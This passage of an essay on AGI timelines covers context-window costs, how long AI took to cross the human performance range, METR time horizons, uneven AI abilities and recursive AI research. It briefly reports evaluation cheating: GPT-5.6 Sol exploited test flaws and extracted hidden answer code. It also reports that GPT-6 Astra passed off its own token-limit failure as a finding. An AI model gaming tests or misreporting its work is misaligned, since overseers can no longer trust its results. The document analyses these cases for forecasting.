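The length of the context window needed depends on what is recorded. Ten million tokens hold 100 days of reading and thinking at 100,000 tokens a day. Epoch AI suggests that about 40 million might be enough for several months' experience if text and sound can capture it, though by its own arithmetic that would cover a full year. Recording everything on the screen takes far more tokens. Ten billion hold eight months of continuous recording, or nearly 700 eight-hour working days.

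The two estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, and the difference depends on how much of a job people can put into words. An editor's job might fit into 40 million tokens, but a surgeon's or an electrician's probably wouldn't. Even an office worker learns a good deal from other people's faces in meetings. Someone would also have to record all this and give the model access to it.

The model wouldn't have to keep everything in its original form. Epoch AI describes a proposal called sleep-time compute, in which a model uses idle time to review recent work and connect it with information it already has. Developers could store the result as text or in the numerical form the model uses internally, which can hold more than a written summary. They could also train the model to make better use of these records. One reason for optimism is that reasoning models can sometimes notice and correct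 their own mistakes as they work. If the corrections stayed in the context window, the model might avoid the same mistakes next month.

If this worked, it would greatly help the information-intake argument. A model with a year's record of one job could search it exactly, and a company could copy the model as soon as it had learned the job. But a model that goes over the day's work and keeps the useful parts would be gaining experience roughly as people do, by selecting and condensing, which Lawrence thinks people have to do.

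Cost is the most obvious obstacle. At Gemini 4 Neon's price of $3 for a million tokens, reading ten million tokens costs $30 and reading ten billion costs $30,000. Developers can save the processed context and reuse it, but storing it takes a lot of memory. At 320 kilobytes a token, the figure for Llama 3 70B, ten million tokens take 3.2 terabytes and ten billion take 3,200 terabytes. Computation can grow even faster, because a standard language model compares each token with every earlier one. A context 10,000 times as long requires about 100 million times as many comparisons. Some designs need less computation, and prices keep falling, but the lower end of Epoch AI's range still looks much more practical than the upper end.

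Models can also become incoherent long before the context window is full. Epoch AI gives the example of Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small vending-machine business. Some models did well for a while, then became incoherent and lost large sums. In long conversations, models can give too much weight to their earlier mistakes, and users often find it easier to start again. That would be a serious problem for a model that learns from a record of months of its own work, because the record would include its mistakes. Newer models stay coherent for longer, but a job that lasts months is a much harder test than a long conversation.

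The remaining obstacle is the time experiments take. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who observes that experiments are easy to repeat when a model answers instantly and much harder when it takes three hours. Brown calls this perhaps "the strongest case for long timelines". Researchers can run many experiments at once, but they often need one result before they can choose the next. If it takes a month to find out whether a model has learned a job, researchers can complete only about 12 rounds a year, no matter how fast the model reads.

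## How long AI has taken to pass from weak to superhuman performance

Chess programs took about half a century to get from beginner to world champion, whereas Yudkowsky's diagram implies that AI should get from the village idiot to Einstein in very little time.

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, has compiled a record of how long AI took to cross the range of human performance on various tasks. For each task, its researchers looked for the year a program first matched a human beginner and the year one first outperformed the best person, then counted the years between. For some tasks they had to use a higher starting level or a lower finishing level. They published most of the results in October 2020, including *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

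| Task | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best person, 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | About level with the best person, 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | Above the best person, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below a specialist, 1996 | Specialist, 2016 | 20 |
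| ImageNet, sorting photographs into categories | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

### Where the dates come from

Chess has the best data, because the Elo system gives every player a rating. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level, which it sets at a rating of 800, to superhuman. The start date, 1957, comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and another unsourced diagram shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, against 2851 for Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated person. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player overall. Ending at that match would give 40 years.

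The records for the other board games are weaker. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. Nobody seems to have recorded how well it played then, but by 1962 it had beaten a decent amateur. The crossing ended in 1994, at least 32 years after it began, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about how well the early programs played, because they rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings.

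The 20-year estimate for StarCraft may be too short. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts with AI play in the original game and ends with AI play in its sequel. The start date is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is based on DeepMind's AlphaStar beating a strong professional 5–0, but that opponent was not the world's best, and AlphaStar would compare less well with human players if it could give commands only as fast as a person.

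The ImageNet figure depends on very few people. A player sees a photograph, guesses five categories, and scores a point if one is right. To find the beginner's level, researchers at AI Impacts tested themselves and a few friends, five people in all (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020). Their scores ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. The program AlexNet passed that median in 2012 with 84.7%. The top of the human range comes from a single annotator, who had learned many of the categories and scored 94.9%. A program scored 95.5% in 2015.

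If AI Impacts had used the best of its five players as the beginner, AlexNet would have fallen short of beginner level and the crossing would have started later. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that followed the same template, instead set the beginner level at about twice the trained person's error rate and the superhuman level at half that person's rate, which gives a crossing from 2013 to 2017. Under either project's definitions, the crossing took a few years.

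The choice of measure matters most for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) gives the crossing time as about ten years, but the dates in the study are 1996 and late 2016, which are twenty years apart. The 1996 program caught 88.4% of cases, compared with 82% for the average ophthalmologist, but it correctly cleared only 83.5% of healthy eyes, compared with the doctors' 95%. Whether it was below specialist level therefore depends on how much weight false alarms are given. The study does not show how long AI took to get from a beginner's level to a specialist's, because none of the programs in it was as weak as a beginner.

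### What the older cases predict

Hofstadter's objection to Yudkowsky's diagram looks right at least for chess, where the human range is wide. If Moravec's diagram is right, the first complete chess program already played like a beginner, so programs spent almost no time below the human range and 49 years inside it. Programs improved only slightly faster after leaving it. They gained about 43 rating points a year until they passed the best person at 2902, and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best program was rated 3558.

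AGI, as Genewein and colleagues define it, starts at the median person, so the time AI takes to improve from beginner to average shouldn't count. AI Impacts gives 1500 as an average chess rating. A program gaining 43 points a year would take 32 years to get from there to Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. Programs for limit hold 'em, a common form of poker, took 18 years to go from better than average in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

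But for most of that time, only small groups worked on these programs, and their computers were slow. One person wrote the first draughts program in his spare time. If computing power doubled roughly every two years from 1957 to 2006, it grew about 24-million-fold while chess programs crossed the human range. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same increase takes a little over seven years. The true equivalent is probably longer, because chess programs also gained from better algorithms, which effective compute includes but my hardware figure does not.

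On the other hand, AI may take longer to master tasks that lack the advantages of games and image recognition. Games have clear winners, and photographs can come with labels, so researchers could score each attempt automatically and collect or generate plenty of data.

Superhuman performance also means different things on different scales. A chess rating has no known upper limit, so it can show how far a program is ahead of people. Draughts has a limit, which researchers reached in 2007 by proving that perfect play from the start leads to a draw. ImageNet leaves little room to score above a trained person, who was already right about 95% of the time, and about 6% of its labels are wrong. We can't tell from the score whether a program that passes people on such a test is slightly or vastly better than they are.

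### Recent crossings by general models

General models have crossed the human range in mathematics much faster than programs did in board games. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model it tested got 6.9% right, while a computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% on a sample of 500 of the problems in September 2024. So models went from below the student to above the medallist in at most three and a half years, and probably in little more than two. However, two people's scores are weak evidence of the human range, and the problems had been public for years when o1 was tested.

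The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to paid work. It has 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, and The Decoder reports that they came from 358 freelancers. The projects include making a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, producing a one-minute animated advertisement, and drawing a floor plan from a scanned survey. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

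The best agent at first scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, which is about 16 times the first score, 13 months earlier.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models stronger software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The software around a model can greatly affect its score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software and 62.7% with the standard version on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments.

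The human range on the Remote Labor Index is hard to locate. Most people can't model a ring or animate an advertisement, so a typical person would probably score close to zero, as the first agents did. If two equally good freelancers did the same project and ties were impossible, each would win half the time. Ties count as successes, so a second professional should score somewhat above 50%, rather than 100%. By that reasoning, 41.3% is fairly close to a specialist's level, and the same model is being compared with a different specialist on each project.

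### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

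p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are by how long they take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

Requiring a higher success rate greatly shortens a model's time horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

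In January, METR (2026) revised its estimates of the horizon to about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon therefore doubled more than nine times in the 42 months between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026.

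The longest horizons are the least certain. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, which should reduce this uncertainty.

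Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

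In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human testers are a small, biased sample. Both criticisms have some merit, but the conclusion is too strong. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which uses realistic projects and human judges, have also risen quickly.

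The index raises another problem for time horizons, because models do no worse on its projects that take people longer. They can produce some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. So although task length is a reasonable measure of difficulty in programming, it is a poor one for remote work in general.

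### Whether crossings have become faster

AI took 30 to 50 years to go from weak to superhuman performance in board games, but two to four years on ImageNet and the competition mathematics benchmark MATH, a reduction of about ten times or more. Most of that reduction had happened by 2015. Progress through this range was only slightly faster on MATH than on ImageNet, if at all, so these cases don't show the time shrinking steadily since deep learning took over.

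The comparison also makes recent crossings look faster, because it includes only those that have finished. Any task on which AI reached the beginner's level in 2016 and has since passed the best person must have taken ten years or less. Tasks that will take thirty years are still in progress, so they are missing from the list. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, for example, rated machines as still below people at handling objects, except in specific tasks. The choice of start date matters too. Researchers often build a new benchmark when older ones have become too easy, so general models are already improving quickly when it appears.

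METR's trend gives a rough estimate of how long the human-level period might last. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, going from a working week to ten working years, about 20,000 hours, would take nine doublings, or a little under three years. Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that beats tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If the horizon had to match the total labour of 10,000 of them, it would take another 13 doublings, or four more years. Nobody has tasks that long to test, and the doubling time could change, especially if AI speeds up AI research. Still, if the trend is informative at these lengths, it suggests that the human-level period would last years.

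### Why a job takes longer to cross than a benchmark

AI reaches human level on different parts of a job at different times. Suppose a job has ten parts, and AI crosses the human range on them one after another, taking a year for each. A benchmark for any one part would show a crossing of one year, but AI would take ten years to cross the human range on the whole job.

Benchmarks tend to cover the parts of a job that are easiest to score. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, so METR compares its time horizons to the work of a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. An experienced employee would often be much faster. The Remote Labor Index is more realistic, but each project still comes with a written brief, so the agent doesn't have to find the client or work out what the client wants.

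Models do worse when a task calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate trial, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

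In medicine, an AI program can match experts in one test years before the field's products work reliably. Google's program matched eight ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic retinopathy in 2016. Researchers later compared seven commercial or experimental algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. Retinal Physician reports that the algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and that most were no better than human graders. These results don't show that Google's program would have failed on the same images. Reading images is also only part of an eye doctor's job.

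AI agents appear to do worse on OpenAI's own research than on METR's benchmark. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs the company's models for users. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents' performance on real research would trail their performance on the benchmark by a little over a year.

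It's less clear whether the gap is growing. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. In October the agents completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, up from 23% in March on tasks half as long. Their horizon on real research therefore more than doubled in seven months.

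## Can a system with uneven abilities be at human level?

Several researchers think no AI will ever have a person's mix of strengths and weaknesses, so it is a mistake to ask how long AI will stay at the human level. They mostly agree that AI's abilities are uneven but draw very different conclusions about timing.

### Objections to the idea of a human level

In Windows on Theory's *The shape of AGI* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak predicted that AI would stay "incomparable to humans" for an extended period after AGI arrives, perhaps longer than AGI took to arrive. By AGI he meant a system that beats the median worker at most tasks in most remote jobs. He didn't expect it to dominate those jobs as quickly as programs came to dominate chess and Go.

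One reason was that ability seems to grow with the logarithm of computing power, so a model ten times as large is only modestly better. GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, and Barak compared the difference to the one between a college student and a high-school student. His other reason was that no single number measures ability at a job. A model that does a job half as well as a person is probably better than the person at some parts and much worse at others, and a larger model won't improve equally at all of them. GPT-4 scored above the median on 20 school exams, but it lost at noughts and crosses without noticing.

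The first reason has held up less well than the second. Barak expected the effective compute that a fixed budget buys to grow tenfold every five to ten years. Estimates by Genewein and colleagues imply a tenfold rise about every eighteen months, excluding growth in spending. So even if ability grows only with the logarithm of compute, it should be growing several times faster than he assumed. The second reason, about mixtures of skills, doesn't depend on the speed of progress.

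Simon Möller starts from much the same observation in a short post on the forum LessWrong. Language models know more about most topics than any one person and think faster, but they are worse at strategic planning and at staying coherent over long periods. Möller concludes that by the time they reach human level in every ability, they will be superhuman overall. He would therefore drop the term "human-level" and talk only about AGI.

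Barak expects a long period in which AI and people have different strengths, and Möller expects no human-level period at all. They can both be right because they define AGI differently. Barak counts AI as AGI once it beats the median worker at most tasks, while Möller waits until it has no weaknesses left. Möller would therefore count the years between those two points as before AGI.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute uses several levels instead of one. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), he distinguishes systems that compete with average people, systems that compete with experts, "full" AGI that does roughly all intellectual work at least as well as top experts, and superintelligence beyond that. He put OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, in the lowest grade, so on his scale AI has already been in the human range for more than two years.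 That grade is fairly lenient, though. Aguirre compares using such a system to having a smart but limited temp.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption of AI, argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. They expect that AGI, unlike the first atomic bomb, will not be obvious when it arrives and will not have immediate effects. They imagine a much more competent version of the models of 2025 that always finds the right web page and can download and run any code it needs, such as a chess engine when asked to play chess. This system might meet several definitions of AGI and still fail at many real tasks, partly because it couldn't learn new skills from experience. In their view, people could judge only in retrospect whether it had been AGI.

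That is a good reason for governments and businesses not to act on a company's announcement that it has built AGI. But the length of the period can still be meaningful, just as a recession has a length even though economists often date its start months after it has begun.

### Specialists that learn quickly

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further and propose giving up on generality. They argue that people aren't general either, because evolution fitted them to a narrow range of tasks, and that people overlook the other tasks because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it. An ordinary programmer can now produce software that plays far better than he does.

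Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer that people never have enough of any of these and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

Their preferred goal is a system that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which rules out a single algorithm that works best on every problem. For example, an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry should be worse at predicting protein structures than an AI built only for that.

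The theorem is weaker support than it sounds, because it covers all possible problems, and the problems people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help. A version of Claude, a general-purpose model, also did much of the work on the most famous mathematical proof of 2026, which counts against the strong version of their claim.

Measuring the speed of learning is more promising, because a system that learned every job faster than a person would soon lose its weaknesses. But AI's speed of learning is uneven too. The ARC Prize Foundation said in a statement on OpenAI's launch page that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, the test of how efficiently AI learns unfamiliar puzzles. Yet the agents that took the *Continual Learning Exam* showed little sign of improving from one assignment to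 the next in the same job.

### Measuring the whole profile

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test them separately. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, apply that work to machines. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide those into ten abilities worth ten points each. A system that scores 100 is AGI. These were the results for two models:

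| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds, images and video in mind | 2 | 4 |
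| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, avoiding invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognising, reasoning about and creating images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting, simple sums | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the test items are easy for people, such as saying what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete or, in the memory tests, recalling the gist of a story. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

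The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half more years. But mathematics, reasoning and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory contributed none. The trend in the total therefore poorly predicts when the last ability will reach human level.

The profile also suggests that larger context windows would close only part of the gap to human level. They should help most with working memory, whose tests include answering questions about a long video, but full marks for working memory would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57 to 63.

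Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score to measure progress toward human level, so its maximum is human level. A model gets no extra points for multiplying a million times faster than a person. A later model could reach 100 with some abilities barely at human level and others far beyond any expert's, and the score wouldn't show how close it was to superintelligence.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging whether a system is AGI, rates this approach highly for stating exactly whom the machine has to match. It concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail because they don't match an educated adult across the whole profile. It also says it is unclear whether a system passes if it shows an ability only when prompted. This could matter a lot for memory, because agents can now save notes and look them up later. Some assessors would count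 that as remembering, while others would consider it a workaround for not remembering.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a cluttered chart

AI has improved greatly since GPT-5, which is now several releases old. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture, about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Alpöge chose which avenues to explore, Claude proposed and developed the arguments, and by the end Claude had far surpassed him.

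The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. The mathematician James Maynard was delighted by the result, but called it "slightly unsatisfying" to get it from an AI. He also pointed out that nobody fully understands the proof yet.

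A month earlier, Epoch AI had tested whether models could do its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

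Some of the mistakes were surprisingly basic. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a chart with too much information.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Hong found that neither met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The tested models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to notice their own mistakes.

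The comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is a little unfair. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude and guided it for weeks, and many great mathematicians would also be poor graphic designers. Epoch AI's test was small and its standard was strict. Epoch AI had also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. Still, it is odd that one kind of system can help settle a problem that mathematicians couldn't solve for 167 years and also fail at tasks an office does every week.

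The two kinds of work differ most clearly in how easily someone can check them. Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. No program can check whether a chart is too cluttered or an experiment is worth running. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, describes a similar pattern in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026). He defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. The model wrote a research paper on what happened when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1. Mollick thought it better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model added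 a new analysis in response to each criticism and never cut anything. He also asked it to turn a notoriously hard literature course into an enjoyable website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but hadn't identified any of them itself.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz similarly describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

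Benchmarks show much less of this unevenness. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on Epoch AI's index. A computer can check answers in both subjects. The gap is bigger between work that a computer can check and the rest of a job.

### A model based on the slowest ability

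A simple model shows how uneven abilities could affect the length of the human-level period. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that human level is 100 on every ability, that superintelligence requires a margin S of 40 points above that, and that each ability rises steadily:

| Ability | Today | Gain per year | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 30 | 210 | 330 |
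| Judgment | 80 | 20 | 140 | 220 |
| Learning on the job | 70 | 10 | 100 | 140 |

If AGI has to match people at everything, it arrives when learning on the job reaches 100, in year 3. Superintelligence arrives when the same ability reaches 140, in year 7. When one ability is last to reach both levels and rises at a rate r, the formula is:

human-level period = S / r

Here that is 40 / 10, or four years. How good the system is at mathematics makes no difference.

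If a different ability is the last to reach the superhuman level, the period is longer. Suppose the system also negotiates, starting at 95 and gaining 5 points a year. It matches people at negotiation after one year but doesn't reach 140 until year 9, so the period lasts six years instead of four. As long as every ability rises steadily, the period can't be shorter than S divided by the rate of the last ability to reach human level.

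The definitions matter as much as the rates. Without negotiation, the same three abilities give these results, where the "typical" ability is the middle one of the three:

| AGI arrives when | Superintelligence arrives when | AGI | Superintelligence | Human-level period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slowest ability reaches 100 | The slowest ability reaches 140 | Year 3 | Year 7 | 4 years |
| The typical ability reaches 100 | The slowest ability reaches 140 | Year 1 | Year 7 | 6 years |
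| The typical ability reaches 100 | The typical ability reaches 140 | Year 1 | Year 3 | 2 years |
| The average reaches 100 | The average reaches 140 | Year 0.5 | Year 2.5 | 2 years |
| The slowest ability reaches 100 | The average reaches 140 | Year 3 | Year 2.5 | None |

The last row is Möller's position. If AGI must have no weaknesses but superintelligence only has to be superhuman overall, superintelligence comes first. The second row gives the longest human-level period in the table and is closest to the usual definitions, in which AGI matches a typical person on most tasks and superintelligence is far better on virtually all of them. Under those definitions, uneven abilities lengthen the human-level period, because AI becomes AGI once its typical abilities are good enough but isn't superintelligent until its worst ones are far better than a person's.

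### What greater intake would change

If both dates in the model depend on the system's slowest ability, neither changes when larger context windows improve only its mathematics or other things it already does well. If longer contexts instead give learning on the job a one-time boost of 20 points, AGI arrives in year 1 and superintelligence in year 5. Both dates are two years earlier, so the period between them still lasts four years. Taking in more information shortens the period only if it makes the slowest ability improve faster. If learning on the job gained 20 points a year instead of 10, the period would last two years.

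Some people expect models to learn jobs faster if they can take in more information. Epoch AI, for example, suggests that models could learn a job from a very long record of their own work. But a context window that merely held more documents would probably do little to improve a model's taste in charts.

People who think AI lacks one important ability expect a breakthrough to eliminate the human-level period, and a large enough one could. Suppose learning on the job stays at 70 until year 4 and then jumps to 140. By then the other two abilities are already above 140, so AI goes straight from below human level to superintelligence. But if the breakthrough comes today, judgment is still at 80, so it becomes the slowest ability and the period lasts from year 1 to year 3.

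So the missing-ability argument works only if every other ability is already superhuman when the breakthrough comes. That wasn't close to true in 2025, when GPT-5 fell short of full marks on eight of the ten abilities in its profile. The failures of late 2026 also look varied, and include trouble reading cluttered charts, interpreting experiments and following long videos.

These weaknesses may have a common cause, though. New employees make many of the same mistakes and stop making them after a few months of correction. If models could learn from feedback and judge their own work, their charts and experiments might improve together. In that case, treating the weaknesses as separate would make the human-level period look longer than it will be.

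The assumption of steady progress is also doubtful. Developers have good reason to work hardest on whatever holds their products back, so the ability that is improving most slowly may speed up. Progress can be very fast once an ability starts to improve. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But learning to judge which research is worth doing may take much longer than learning a game.

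### When strong abilities make up for weak ones

Few tasks fit either extreme, in which a weakness counts for everything or a strength fully cancels it. A standard formula covers the range between them:

M = ( (1/n) · Σ aᵢ^p )^(1/p)

Here aᵢ is the level of each of n abilities, and p sets how much strong abilities make up for weak ones. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p falls, weaknesses count for more, and when p is very negative, M is close to the level of the weakest ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores models using a range of values for p.

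GPT-5's score depends heavily on the choice of p. The formula gives its profile 57% when p is 1 and 49% when p is 0.5. As p approaches zero, so does the score, because the model got no points for storing memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* justifies the stricter scoring by analogy with people, in whom an extreme deficit in one faculty usually impairs many others.

The analogy is only partly convincing for machines, which can sometimes work around a weakness. A model that plays chess badly but programs well can run a chess engine, and an agent that forgets can keep notes. People can also make up for a model's weakness, as Alpöge did by steering Claude toward promising ideas. Barak expects companies to reorganise work around AI in this way, citing translation, where a machine often writes the first draft and a person corrects it.

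Poor judgment is harder to make up for, because using a tool or asking for help depends on recognising the need for it. GPT-6 Astra could have fixed the token limit that ruined its experiment, but it didn't detect that anything was wrong.

Uneven abilities matter for superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because the system has to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. Experts have different weaknesses, so one often notices what another misses. A million copies of one model all have the same weaknesses. Combining models from different companies might help, since Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra in software engineering but behind it overall. However, neither model met Epoch AI's standard on any task.

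Skill at AI research could make up for more weaknesses than any other strength. A system far better than people at AI research could work on its own weakest ability, and so raise the rate r, on which the length of the period depends.

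## How quickly AI that does AI research would end the period

An AI that is good at AI research can help build a better AI, which can then do more of the research on its own successor. This is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, except that today's forecasters expect it to start earlier, with AI about as good as the engineers who built it. Most people who expect a short human-level period rely on this argument. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

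### When the loop speeds up

Each improvement in AI has two effects on the next one. It lets a company get more research done, because the AI does more of the work or does it better. It also leaves harder problems, because researchers tend to solve the easy ones first. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between these two effects. Progress accelerates if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

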